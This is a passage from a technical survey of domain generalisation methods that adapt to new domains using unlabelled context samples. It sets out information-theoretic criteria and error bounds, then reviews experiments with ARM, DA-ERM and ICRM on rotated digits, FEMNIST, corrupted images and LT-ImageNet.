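| Gain | $I(S; Y \mid X) > 0$ | The samples add information about the label | 0.17 bits |
| Identification | $I(D; S \mid X) > 0$ | The samples add information about the domain | 0.28 bits |
| Relevance | $I(Y; D \mid X) > 0$ | The domain adds information about the label | 0.53 bits |

The gain criterion is the one that matters for prediction. $I(S; Y \mid X)$ is the amount by which the samples can lower the best achievable cross-entropy loss. The other two criteria are necessary for it, because the samples are connected to the label only through the domain. For a model that already has $X$ and $D$, the context set adds nothing about $Y$, and it follows that

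$$I(S; Y \mid X) \;\le\; \min\big\{\, I(D; S \mid X),\; I(Y; D \mid X) \,\big\}.$$

If either quantity on the right is zero, so is the gain.

A context set does not improve a prediction when a single input already reveals its domain. For example, the edge of a magnetic resonance image might show which brand of scanner produced it, while the diagnosis depends on the centre. The brand may matter a great deal for the diagnosis, but an ordinary classifier can detect it from the image, so adding a brand label would not help either.

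Meeting both criteria does not guarantee a gain. Müller and colleagues give a counterexample with three domains, which simple numbers can illustrate. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2 in domains 1 and 2, and between 1 and 3 in domain 3. Inputs below 1 are positive in domain 1 and negative in domain 2. Above 1, all three domains follow the same rule. Unlabelled samples help to identify the domain because they distinguish domain 3 from the other two, and the domain is relevant to the label of any input below 1. But those inputs come only from domains 1 and 2, which the samples do not distinguish, so the samples do not improve the prediction.

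The relevance criterion is sufficient if the context set identifies the domain with certainty, because then $I(S; Y \mid X) = I(Y; D \mid X)$ and the samples are as useful as a domain label. Müller and colleagues found that fairly small context sets identified the domain almost perfectly in most of their data sets. They also prove a version of this result that allows some error in identifying the domain, provided that the error is less informative about the label than the domain is.

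However, recognising a training domain is easier than predicting in a new one. A classifier may learn the right rule for each of three hospitals and recognise each hospital from its scans, yet have no basis for choosing a rule for a fourth. The criteria establish whether the information is present, but the classifier must still learn from its training domains how to use it.

### Covariate shift and restricted models

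Under pure covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in every domain, so once $x$ is known, the domain adds no information about the label ($I(Y; D \mid X) = 0$). A context set therefore cannot improve on the best ordinary classifier. In the earlier disease classifier example, samples that reveal whether a patient is a volunteer or a member of the public would not change the prediction.

Müller and colleagues therefore expect context to help under what they call source component shift, where the domain affects both the inputs and their relation to the labels.

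The result for covariate shift applies only to ideal predictors. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which a restricted model can still gain from knowing the domain. Inputs in one domain are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and are labelled positive above 1. In another, they are spread evenly between 4 and 6 and are labelled positive above 5. The two ranges do not overlap, so one function of $x$ gives the correct label everywhere. But suppose the model can only apply a single threshold. If 60% of the data come from the lower domain, the best threshold is 1. The model then labels everything in the upper domain positive and is wrong on half of it, so its overall error rate is 20%. If the model also receives a domain number $m$, equal to 1 or 2, it can predict the sign of $x - 4m + 3$. This puts the threshold at 1 in the lower domain and at 5 in the upper, and the error rate falls to zero.

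A model with three thresholds could do this without $m$. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that when one classifier is best in every domain, a model with domain information can do at least as well as a model of the same size without it, but any advantage disappears once the models are flexible enough. They use this to explain why Dubey and colleagues and others report gains on image benchmarks where a single classifier should suit all domains. A gain on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the labelling rule differs between domains.

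Restricted models can also mislead in the opposite direction. Müller and colleagues warn that a network with too little capacity or training data may fail to use useful information in a context set. They estimate the criteria on PACS and Office-Home by comparing trained models, so the estimates depend partly on those models.

### Gains in accuracy under posterior drift

A sample can reduce uncertainty without improving accuracy. In the pneumonia example, a sample of January patients would meet the gain criterion because it would let a model correct its probabilities and lower its cross-entropy loss. But the model's answers, and therefore its accuracy, would stay the same.

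Zhu and colleagues therefore analyse error rates directly. Let $M$ be any summary of the domain, such as a set of unlabelled samples. They compare the lowest possible error rate for a classifier that receives only $x$, for one that receives $x$ and $M$, and for one that knows the domain exactly:

$$R_{\text{pool}} \;\ge\; R_{\text{DI}} \;\ge\; R_{\text{full}}$$

For the ambiguous character, the three rates are 0.5, 0.26 and 0.1.

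The size of the gain depends on how often the summary changes the best prediction, and how confident the new prediction is. Define the margin $\gamma(x, m)$ as the probability of the most likely label, given $x$ and $m$, minus the probability of the second most likely. If $f_{\text{pool}}$ and $f_{\text{DI}}$ are the best classifiers without and with the summary, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X, M)\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{DI}}\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{DI}} \;\le\; P\big(f_{\text{pool}} \ne f_{\text{DI}}\big)$$

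where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the two classifiers disagree and 0 otherwise. In the example, the more likely reading has a probability of 0.74 given the samples, and the other has 0.26, so the margin is 0.48. A pooled classifier that always predicts "a" disagrees with the informed one half the time. The lower bound is thus 0.24, and the upper bound is 0.5. The true gain is also 0.24. With two classes the lower bound is always exact, because switching labels changes the probability of being right by exactly the margin.

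A similar pair of bounds applies to the difference in error between having a summary and knowing the domain. Blanchard and colleagues had shown only that this difference is never negative, and when it is zero. In the example, the samples point to the wrong type 20% of the time, and the margin for a known type is 0.8. Having only the summary therefore raises the error by $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, from 0.1 to 0.26.

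Zhu and colleagues use the margin to define posterior drift formally. A problem belongs to the class $\Pi(\gamma, \epsilon)$ if two conditions hold. The margin is at least $\gamma$ for every input and summary. And if chance picks two of the summaries that could accompany the same input, their best labels differ with probability at least $\epsilon$. For every problem in this class,

$$R_{\text{pool}} - R_{\text{DI}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

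Suppose one character in ten is ambiguous, the rest have only one possible reading, and the summary reveals the writer's type. The smallest margin is 0.8. Two random summaries imply different labels for half of the ambiguous characters, so $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The guaranteed gain is 0.02, and the actual gain is 0.04.

The guarantee is weak in practice because it uses the smallest margin anywhere. Real data usually include some inputs for which two labels are almost equally likely, and even one such input brings $\gamma$ close to zero. The earlier bounds avoid this by averaging the margin over the inputs where the predictions differ.

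### The adaptivity gap

The adaptivity gap of Dubey and colleagues also compares a shared classifier with a specialised one, but within a fixed family of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all networks of a given architecture. Let $L_D(f)$ be the expected loss of classifier $f$ in domain $D$, and let

$$f_D = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L_D(f), \qquad f_* = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_D(f)\big].$$

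The adaptivity gap for $D$ is the distance between $f_D$, the best classifier for that domain, and $f_*$, the best on average. Dubey and colleagues do not specify the distance measure, but the extra loss $L_D(f_*) - L_D(f_D)$ is a convenient choice. If $f_*$ always labels the ambiguous character "a", the gap in error rate is 0 for type A writers and 0.8 for type B writers, or 0.4 on average.

The gap can be large even for a domain that closely resembles some of the training domains, because $f_*$ has to fit all of them at once. The gap also depends on $\mathcal{F}$. In the single-threshold example, the gap for the upper domain is 0.5 even though the labelling rule is the same everywhere, while a model with three thresholds has no gap.

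The adaptivity gap is the most that adapting within $\mathcal{F}$ can improve the prediction. A domain embedding is computed from samples, so how much of the gap it can close depends on what they show about the domain. In the ambiguous-character example, samples that identify the domain correctly 80% of the time close 0.24 of the 0.4 gap.

### Error bounds for a finite number of domains

A real model learns from $N$ domains with $n$ examples each, and its training loss may be a poor guide to its loss in a new domain. Blanchard and colleagues bound the difference for their kernel method. Let $\hat L(f)$ be the average training loss and $L(f)$ the expected loss in a randomly picked new domain. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every predictor $f$ whose norm is at most $R$ satisfies, leaving out constants,

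$$\big|\hat L(f) - L(f)\big| \;\lesssim\; R\left(\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\alpha/2} + \frac{R}{\sqrt{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The norm limits how sharply the predictor can vary with the input and the domain. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on the kernel between domains and is 1 for the Gaussian kernel on their embeddings.

The term with $n$ arises because the method estimates each training domain's input distribution from a sample, and the terms with $N$ arise because the training domains are themselves a sample. Adding examples to each domain shrinks only the term with $n$. With three training domains, as on PACS, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.58 however many images each domain contains. With the 262 training writers of FEMNIST, it is 0.06.

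Pooled training corresponds to a constant kernel between domains, so errors in estimating the input distributions cannot affect its predictions, and the term with $n$ disappears. A domain embedding therefore makes the training loss a somewhat less reliable guide to performance in new domains. The embedding is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than it adds in estimation error. Dubey and colleagues draw a similar contrast with invariant-feature methods. They say that those methods reduce the gap between training and test loss by limiting how much the loss varies between domains, whereas DA-ERM uses a larger family of functions to reach a lower loss.

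Blanchard and colleagues also prove that their method is consistent, meaning that as $N$ and $n$ both grow, its loss converges to the lowest that any predictor based on $P_X$ and $x$ can achieve. The result requires kernels rich enough to approximate any continuous function, a penalty on the norm that shrinks slowly enough, and an $N$ that grows faster than $\log n$ but no faster than some power of $n$. If the input distribution determines the labelling rule, the method performs as well on average, in the limit, as the best classifier for each domain.

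Consistency does not establish how quickly this happens. In *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023) note that the rate was unknown and derive one for a different method under stronger assumptions. They first fit a separate regression function in each training domain, then learn a linear map from the domains' kernel mean embeddings to these functions. For a new domain, the map turns the embedding of its unlabelled inputs into a predictor. If the true relation is linear apart from random noise, and further regularity conditions hold, the excess squared error falls with the number of domains $N$ at a rate between $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/N$.

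The linearity assumption is restrictive. Blanchard and colleagues avoid it with their exponential kernel, but their method has no comparable rate.

### Error from the domain embedding

Dubey and colleagues refine the bound using the typical error of a domain embedding averaged over $n$ random samples. This error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the feature variances within the domain. If the classifier's output changes only gradually with the embedding, a small error in the embedding causes only a small error in the prediction.

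Dubey and colleagues carry this over to the loss. Leaving out constants and the dependence on $\delta$, and taking $\alpha = 1$, their bound is

$$\big|\hat L(f) - L(f)\big| \;\lesssim\; R\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} + \frac{R}{\sqrt N}.$$

In the earlier bound, the constant multiplying the term with $n$ depends on the largest value the features can take. In this bound, it depends on their actual spread, and this dependence is the theoretical argument for training $\Phi$ with the prototypical loss.

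The bound also implies a trade-off when the total number of examples $T = nN$ is fixed. Splitting them among more domains gives a better sample of domains but a worse estimate of each one. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the sum of the two terms is smallest at $N = \sqrt{T}/\sigma$. With 62,500 examples, that is 250 domains of 250 examples each if $\sigma = 1$, or 500 domains of 125 each if $\sigma = 0.5$.

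These results apply only loosely to DA-ERM. The proof covers predictors in a kernel space and treats $\Phi$ as given, but DA-ERM uses deep networks and trains $\Phi$ on the same domains. A network can cluster the domains it trained on more tightly than a new one, which makes $\sigma$ larger for the new domain. Both error bounds also define $L(f)$ for a model given the new domain's exact input distribution, and estimating that distribution from a context set of a few images adds further error.

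### Guarantees for in-context risk minimisation

Gupta and colleagues study what ICRM can learn as its context grows. At every context length, an ideal ICRM model trained with cross-entropy outputs the true probability of the label given the input and the context. How much the context $C_t$ improves the prediction therefore depends on how much information its $t$ unlabelled inputs add about the label.

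Their main theorem makes two assumptions. The domain affects the label of an input $x$ only through some property $\theta$ of the domain, such as the writer's type. There also has to be a function $b(x, C_t)$ that converges to $\theta$ as the context grows. Then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, D),$$

where $H$ is the lowest achievable cross-entropy. With a long enough context, ICRM does as well as a model that knows the domain, and if the domain is relevant to the label, it does better than pooled training.

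In the proof, the loss with the context is at least the loss with the domain, because the domain contains everything the context could reveal about the label. It is at most the loss with $b(x, C_t)$, because the model can compute $b(x, C_t)$ from the context. As $b$ approaches $\theta$, the two bounds converge.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that $b$ exists, which means that every relevant property of the domain can be determined from enough unlabelled inputs. Blanchard and colleagues' condition on the labelling rule has the same role. No such $b$ exists in the counterexample with three domains, because domains 1 and 2 have identical inputs but different rules. The theorem also assumes that its contexts come from the same domains as the training data.

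Gupta and colleagues prove a second result for short contexts. They assume that the input and the domain are statistically dependent, and that the two together contain all the information in the system about the label. Each context input, including the first, then lowers the best achievable cross-entropy. The result has to exclude cases like the three-domain counterexample, which meets both assumptions even though no context improves the prediction.

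The improvement is in cross-entropy, and accuracy can rise less steadily. Suppose that each of a writer's other characters independently indicates the right type 60% of the time. One such character raises accuracy on the ambiguous shape from 50% to 58%. A second leaves accuracy at 58%, because the two characters either agree, which doesn't change the prediction, or cancel out. The second character still lowers cross-entropy, because agreement justifies more confidence. Three characters raise accuracy to 62%, and 25 raise it to 78%.

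### A stable coefficient revealed by domain means

Context can also help a model learn a relation that holds in every domain. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem in which the label depends on one input and on the domain's average of another:

$$y = \alpha x_1 + \beta \mu_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad \mu_2 = \mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid D]$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in all domains. A pooled model receives only $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it has to use $x_2$ as a noisy substitute for $\mu_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, this also distorts its coefficient for $x_1$.

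For instance, let $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and leave out the noise in $y$. Suppose that in the training domains $x_2 = \mu_2 + x_1 + v$, and that $x_1$, $v$ and $\mu_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference $x_2 - x_1$ equals $\mu_2 + v$, and since both parts vary equally, the best guess for $\mu_2$ is half of it. The pooled model therefore predicts

$$\hat y = x_1 + \tfrac12(x_2 - x_1) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2,$$

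with a coefficient of ½ for $x_1$ instead of 1. A model that also receives the domain means learns $\hat y = x_1 + \mu_2$, which is exact.

The distorted coefficient does little harm in domains like the training ones, where the pooled model has a mean squared error of 0.5. But suppose that in a new domain $x_2$ no longer varies with $x_1$, so that $x_2 = \mu_2 + v$, and the variance of $x_1$ is 100. The wrong coefficient alone adds 25 to the pooled model's error, while the model with domain means is still exact. If the model with domain means has no context and uses 0 in place of $\mu_2$, its expected error is 1, which is higher than the pooled model's error in the original domains but far lower than its error in the new one.

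Invariant-feature methods remove features to find a stable relation, but in this example the relation becomes stable only when $\mu_2$ is added as a feature, because the expected label for a given $x_1$ depends on $\mu_2$, which varies between domains. Gupta and colleagues supply the domain means directly in this example. A real ICRM model would have to learn from the label loss that the average of $x_2$ is the useful summary.

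### Test domains unlike the training domains

Another theorem covers domains outside the training set. Gupta and colleagues assume that there are two classes and that the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution in every domain. A domain is then a list of numbers $\gamma_D$ containing the frequency, mean and covariance of class 0, followed by those of class 1. The theorem also holds for smooth, invertible transformations of such inputs.

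With unlimited unlabelled inputs, an algorithm can identify the two clusters but not which class each belongs to. The training domains are used to match clusters to classes. Each has its own list $\gamma_D$ and a swapped list $\delta_D$, which exchanges the two classes. Each list is a point in space, and its Voronoi cell is the region closer to it than to any other list. Gupta and colleagues prove that some in-context algorithm makes the best possible predictions in every test domain whose true list falls in the cell of an unswapped training list.

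A one-dimensional example shows what this requires. Suppose the one training domain has class 0 centred at 0 and class 1 at 4. In every domain, both clusters have variance 1 and equal size. The training list then reduces to (0, 4), and the swapped list to (4, 0). A new domain has clusters at 3 and 9. The point (3, 9) is 5.8 away from (0, 4) and 9.1 away from (4, 0), so the algorithm assigns class 0 to the cluster at 3 and class 1 to the cluster at 9, and places its threshold at 6. If the assignment is correct, it is right 99.9% of the time. A pooled classifier would keep the training threshold of 2 and be right about 58% of the time.

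In this case, the cell of (0, 4) contains every domain in which class 1 lies to the right of class 0. The new clusters can be arbitrarily far from the old ones as long as the order stays the same. Gupta and colleagues know of no comparable guarantee for predictors that use only $x$. The theorem requires infinitely long contexts and does not show that a trained transformer finds this algorithm. The guarantee also does not apply if the order reverses. With class 0 at 9 and class 1 at 3, the unlabelled inputs look exactly as they would with the classes swapped, and the algorithm mislabels 99.9% of them.

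## Experiments with constructed shifts

When researchers build the domains themselves, they know how the domains differ and whether unlabelled samples can reveal the difference. This lets them check whether a model benefits from these samples when the theoretical conditions for a gain hold.

### Five domains with a reversed trend

Müller and colleagues generated data with Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Each of their five domains contains 10,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The task is to predict a point's vertical coordinate $y$ from its horizontal coordinate $x$. Within each domain $y$ rises with $x$, but domains further to the right have lower centres.

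A simplified version shows what a model has to learn. Let the centres be (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0). Let the inputs in each domain have variance 1, and let $y$ rise by exactly 1 for each unit of $x$. At $x = 2$, the right answer is 6 in the leftmost domain, 2 in the middle one and −2 in the rightmost. The best single line for the pooled data slopes downwards, with a slope of −⅓, and has a mean squared error of 2.67. But if $m$ is the average input in a domain, one rule is exact in all five:

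$$y = x - 2m + 4$$

A linear model that is given $m$ can learn this rule from four domains and apply it to the fifth. In practice, it has to estimate $m$ from a context set. With 32 samples, the estimate has a typical error of 0.18, which gives a mean squared error of $4/32 \approx 0.13$.

The domains overlap less in the actual data than in this version. A classifier that saw one input identified its domain between 85.5% and 90.8% of the time, depending on the domain, and one that also saw a set of 32 inputs was always right. Closer domains take more samples to tell apart. If two domains have variance 1 and centres half a unit apart, the best guess from a single input is right 60% of the time. Averaging 16 inputs raises this to 84%, and averaging 64 raises it to 98%. Halving the distance quadruples the number of samples needed for the same accuracy. Müller and colleagues found the same pattern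 when they varied the distance between two domains, and the type of network that summarised the samples made little difference.

They then held out each domain in turn and trained linear models on the other four. The model with a context set had a much lower squared error than the one without, in both the training domains and the held-out domain. A model that received the true domain label did slightly better still, as the theory predicts.

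The linear baseline may exaggerate the benefit of context. A single input usually reveals its domain, so even without context, a flexible model could fit a zigzag that rises within each domain and drops between them. Müller and colleagues repeated the experiment with non-linear models and again found gains from context, but some of these models failed when the held-out domain was at one end of the row. In the simplified version, holding out the leftmost domain leaves only the values 1 to 4 for $m$. A flexible model can fit those four values without learning a rule that also works at $m = 0$.

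In an image version of the experiment, the task is to predict an object's size from pictures of squares and circles. In domain $j$, from 1 to 4, the true size is the apparent size plus $j$ times a constant, as if each domain were a microscope with its own calibration. The average background colour also shifts slightly with $j$. The domain could be identified at most half the time from one image, but at least 98% of the time from a set of 128. Müller and colleagues again report large gains from context in both training and held-out domains.

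Both experiments rely on the labelling rule changing in a regular way with something observable in the samples. The background colour and the size correction both change in equal steps from one domain to the next, so a model can predict the correction for an unseen domain, which it could not do if the corrections were random.

### Rotated digits, new writers and new corruptions

Zhang and colleagues compared the three ARM methods with pooled training, DANN and MMD on four image classification problems.

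The first experiment uses MNIST digits, with each image rotated by a multiple of 10° from 0° to 130°. Each of the 14 angles is a domain. The training set is deliberately uneven, with 7,560 images at each angle up to 20° but only 108 each at 120° and 130°. The test set has new digits at the same angles, so this experiment tests adaptation to rare domains rather than unseen ones.

The second problem is FEMNIST, which has 35 test writers who are absent from training. Zhang and colleagues excluded writers with fewer than 100 characters. Some characters, such as a capital and a lower-case "o", are hard to classify in isolation.

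The other two problems use CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, which contain small photographs with artificial corruptions. Each combination of corruption type and severity is a domain. The 56 training domains include snow, frost, changes in contrast, and several kinds of noise and blur. The 22 test domains mostly use other corruption types, such as fog and motion blur.

The ARM methods adapted on batches of 50 images from one domain for the digits and writers, and on batches of 100 for Tiny ImageNet-C. The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst test domain, then the average over test domains. The results are from the final version of the paper and are averaged over three training runs.

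| Method | Rotated digits | New writers | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 74.5 / 93.6 | 62.4 / 79.1 | 54.1 / 70.4 | 20.3 / 41.9 |
| Pooled training, domains sampled equally | 80.3 / 95.1 | 65.7 / 80.3 | Same as above | Same as above |
| DANN | 78.8 / 94.9 | 65.4 / 81.7 | 53.9 / 69.8 | 20.4 / 40.9 |
| MMD | 82.4 / 95.3 | 62.4 / 79.8 | 52.2 / 69.5 | 19.7 / 40.1 |
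| Batch-normalisation adaptation | 78.0 / 94.4 | 65.7 / 80.0 | 60.6 / 70.9 | 26.5 / 42.8 |
| Test-time training | 81.1 / 95.4 | 68.6 / 84.2 | 61.5 / 71.7 | 27.6 / 37.7 |
| ARM-CML | 88.0 / 96.3 | 70.9 / 86.4 | 61.2 / 70.3 | 29.1 / 43.3 |
| ARM-BN | 83.3 / 95.6 | 64.5 / 83.2 | 61.7 / 72.4 | 28.3 / 43.3 |
| ARM-LL | 88.9 / 96.9 | 67.0 / 84.3 | 61.2 / 72.5 | 25.4 / 35.7 |

Test-time training updates the network on test images by having it predict how far an image has been turned, which needs no class labels.

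**Rotated digits.** ARM-CML raised accuracy at the worst angle from 74.5% with pooled training to 88.0%, compared with 82.4% for MMD. An earlier version of the paper reported similar figures of 74.3% for pooled training, 88.7% for ARM-CML and 82.8% for MMD. Some of the gain over pooled training probably has nothing to do with context. ARM picks training domains with equal probability, so one batch in 14 comes from 130°, whereas only 0.3% of the training images do. Pooled training with equal domain sampling reached 80.3% at the worst angle, 7.7 points below ARM-CML. The size of the extra context network is unlikely to explain this remaining gain, because Zhang and colleagues removed two of the prediction network's four convolutional layers to compensate.

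They also tested ARM-CML on this problem without domain labels. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to assign each image to one of 12 categories. Because the network also received the digit's label, the category did not have to encode the digit, and it came to represent rotation. With these categories as training domains, worst-angle accuracy was 81.7%, about halfway between the results in the same version of the paper for pooled training (74.3%) and ARM-CML with the true angles (88.7%).

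**New writers.** Average accuracy was 79.1% for pooled training, 81.7% for DANN and 86.4% for ARM-CML, so ARM-CML made about a third fewer errors than pooled training. The earlier version reported 80.1%, 82.3% and 85.7%. Of the four problems, this one is closest to a real application, because the writers are real people and the test writers are new. However, these accuracies do not show whether ARM-CML adapts to a writer's style or to the mix of characters in the batch. In a batch of mostly digits, for example, a round character is more likely to be a zero.

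The worst-writer figures are less reliable because they depend on a single writer out of 35. ARM-BN's worst-writer figure fell from 72.6% in the earlier version to 64.5% in the final one, while its average changed by only 2.5 points.

**New corruptions.** Corruptions such as fog change an image but not its label, so they cause covariate shift, where context can help only an imperfect classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, adapting batch normalisation in an ordinary model raised accuracy on the worst corruption from 54.1% to 60.6%. ARM-BN reached 61.7%, so most of the gain required no special training. DANN and MMD did slightly worse than pooled training.

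The average results on CIFAR-10-C changed considerably between versions. In the earlier version, batch-normalisation adaptation scored 79.4%, compared with 80.9% for the best method, ARM-BN, and 69.8% for pooled training. In the final version, it is still within two points of the best method, but its lead over pooled training falls from 9.6 points to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to rewritten code, more tuning, and efforts to standardise results across computing environments. Because the lead shrank this much for such reasons, these results are weak evidence about how much adaptation helps on average.

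Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet-C, ARM-LL averaged 35.7%, about six points below pooled training, although it was more accurate than pooled training on the worst corruption. ARM-CML and ARM-BN improved on pooled training in both average and worst-corruption accuracy, but they raised average accuracy by only 1.4 points.

### Domains that differ in which classes are common

Dubey and colleagues built LT-ImageNet to study label shift. They took 500 classes from a large version of ImageNet, excluding those used to pretrain their networks. For each of 50 training domains, they picked 100 classes at random to be common and sampled 350 images of each. They sampled 35 images of each of the other 400, the rare classes. Each training domain therefore has 49,000 images, 71% of them from its common classes. The test domains are new combinations of common and rare classes.

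Each class's images come from the same source in every domain, so the domains differ only in how often each label occurs. Suppose an image could equally well show either of two classes. If the first is common in the current domain and the second is rare, the first is ten times as likely, and choosing it is right 91% of the time. If both are common or both are rare, knowing the domain does not help. Averaged over all domains, knowing which classes are common raises accuracy on such images from 50% to about 76%, but it does not help with images that clearly show one class.

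| Method | New images from training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 70.9% | 53.7% |
| CORAL | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| MMD | 70.9% | 52.8% |
| DA-ERM | 73.4% | 56.1% |

DA-ERM was 2.4 points more accurate than pooled training in new domains and 2.5 points more accurate in the training domains, so the gap of about 17 points between the two kinds of domain did not narrow. CORAL and MMD did slightly worse than pooled training in new domains. This fits the theory that matching feature distributions across domains is harmful when label frequencies differ. Dubey and colleagues give no margins of error for these results, so the small difference between pooled training and CORAL may be due to chance.

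The next experiments varied the class imbalance. When rare classes had less than 5% as many images as common ones, DA-ERM beat pooled training by about 3.5 points on average. With milder imbalance, the lead shrank to about 1.8 points. The two-class example shows the same pattern. Knowing the domain raises accuracy on ambiguous images from 50% to only 57% when rare classes have half as many images as common ones, but to 85% when they have 3% as many.

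The number of training domains also mattered. When Dubey and colleagues added domains of a fixed size, DA-ERM improved more than the other methods. Adding domains also added images, so they repeated the experiment with the total number of images fixed. DA-ERM's advantage still grew with the number of domains, which suggests that variety among the domains matters in itself. Past 100 domains, however, its accuracy dipped slightly.

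Dubey and colleagues attribute the dip to the trade-off in their error bound, where splitting a fixed total among more domains gives a worse estimate of each one. But DA-ERM computes each LT-ImageNet prototype from only 300 images. If the total is that of the standard dataset, 100 domains would still have 24,500 images each, so the prototypes would be no noisier than with fewer domains. The bound also leaves out constants, so it cannot be used to predict a dip near 100 domains. The slight fall at one end of the curve could have other causes, including chance.

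### The choice of shift

Zhang and colleagues say that they chose their four problems because adaptation could help with them, and that they divided the data into training and test sets without considering any method's accuracy. Their results are therefore good evidence that ARM can exploit useful context, but not that useful context is common in practice. The same applies to the experiments with reversed trends and size corrections, whose designers made sure that the rule could be inferred from the samples.

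These experiments also use more training domains than most image benchmarks. ARM trained on 14 angles, 56 corruptions and 262 writers, and DA-ERM on 50 combinations of classes, while PACS offers only three domains for training. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning to adapt takes many domains, because a model can overfit to a few. They expect invariant-feature methods to have trouble with many domains instead, and suggest in the earlier version that a domain classifier like the one in DANN may work less well as the number of domains grows. Comparisons with tens or hundreds of domains may favour adaptation for both reasons.

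Most of the new domains were also created in a similar way to the training ones. The test writers come from the same pool as the training writers, and the common classes in LT-ImageNet are chosen at random in every domain. Only the corruption experiments were designed to use mostly new types of shift, and the average gains in those experiments were small.

A poor choice of domains can make adaptation trivial. In some datasets for studying worst-case accuracy, all examples in a domain have the same label, so an adaptive model can recognise the label from the batch and give the same answer for every image. Zhang and colleagues avoided such datasets for this reason. LT-ImageNet is a much milder case, but its context also helps by indicating which labels are likely. DA-ERM's gain on LT-ImageNet is evidence that a prototype can convey class frequencies, but it doesn't show whether a prototype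 can convey a change in what an image means.

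## Experiments that remove or replace the unlabelled samples

A method that uses unlabelled test samples can beat pooled training for reasons unrelated to those samples, such as a larger network, different proportions of the training domains, or better features. To find the source of a gain, researchers withhold the samples, replace them with samples from another domain, vary their number, or train the model on samples that mix domains.

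The drop in accuracy when a model loses its samples can overstate the benefit of having them. Gupta and colleagues tested ARM-CML, the version of ARM with a learned context vector, on characters from new writers, and it scored 84.6% with 100 unlabelled characters as context and 49.5% with none. Most of that 35-point difference reflects the model's dependence on context, since ARM-CML always trains with a full batch. Pooled training, which needs no context, scored 79.3%, so ARM-CML with context gained only 5.3 points over it.

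### Replacing the embedding in DA-ERM

DA-ERM beats pooled training by one percentage point on Geo-YFCC, the collection of photographs from 62 countries. Dubey and colleagues tested how much of this gain depends on the domain prototype by replacing it with other vectors. The table gives accuracy in new domains.

| What the classifier receives besides the image | Geo-YFCC | LT-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
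| Nothing (pooled training) | 22.4% | 76.9% |
| Embedding of another, randomly chosen domain | 21.3% | 75.3% |
| Average features from the pooled model | 23.0% | 77.9% |
| Average features from an ordinary domain classifier | 23.5% | 78.8% |
| Domain prototype | 23.4% | 80.5% |

The paper labels both columns as top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. But the LT-ImageNet figures appear to be top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses. In the main LT-ImageNet results, DA-ERM has a top-1 accuracy of 56.1% and a top-5 accuracy of 80.5%.

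On Geo-YFCC, giving the classifier another domain's embedding lowers its accuracy by 2.1 points, to below that of pooled training. The classifier therefore uses the embedding, and its extra layers alone do not explain the gain. However, the wrong embedding is misleading as well as uninformative. An embedding from a country where temples are rare may cause the classifier to overlook temples in photographs from Cambodia. A neutral vector, such as the average of all training prototypes, would better test how the classifier performs without information about the domain.

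Most of the gain on Geo-YFCC does not require a special embedding network. Averaging the features of the pooled model, which involves no training on domain labels, gives 0.6 points of the one-point gain. A network trained as an ordinary country classifier does as well as the prototypical one. The differences between these embeddings are small compared with the likely noise. With 15 test countries and about 3,000 test images for each, the choice of images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 points.

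The choice of embedding matters more on LT-ImageNet, where domains differ only in which classes are common. The prototype adds 3.6 points to pooled training, the domain classifier's features add 1.9, and the pooled model's features add 1.0. This may be because, in the main experiments, each embedding averages 300 images on LT-ImageNet and 5,000 on Geo-YFCC. For features with the same spread, the typical error of an average over 300 images is about four times that of an average over 5,000. The prototypical loss reduces this spread, which should help most when the average is noisy.

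### How many samples count as "a few"

Dubey and colleagues say their method needs only a few unlabelled samples. They tested this by varying the number of images in each prototype and measuring accuracy in the validation countries of Geo-YFCC.

| Images per prototype | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 23.7% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 23.4% | 23.4% |

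Accuracy is essentially flat, although an average of 50 images has a typical error more than six times that of an average of 2,000. Dubey and colleagues write that performance declines below 50 images, but give no figures. "A few" therefore means about 50 in these experiments. A clinic with 50 recent scans might have enough, but the results don't show how well the method would work with three.

The curve is also more likely to be flat when the embedding has a small effect. In the test countries the whole gain is about one point, so even a useless prototype might lower accuracy by only about a point. The figures in the table already vary by 0.4 without any trend.

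The results on LT-ImageNet are more surprising, because accuracy in the validation domains was almost the same with 100 images per prototype (56.0%) as with 500 (56.2%). If the sampled images follow a domain's class frequencies, a sample of 100 will include only about half of the domain's 100 common classes, while a sample of 500 will include about 97%. A classifier that used the frequency of each class separately should benefit noticeably from the larger sample, so DA-ERM may rely on coarser information, such as whether a domain has more animals than usual.

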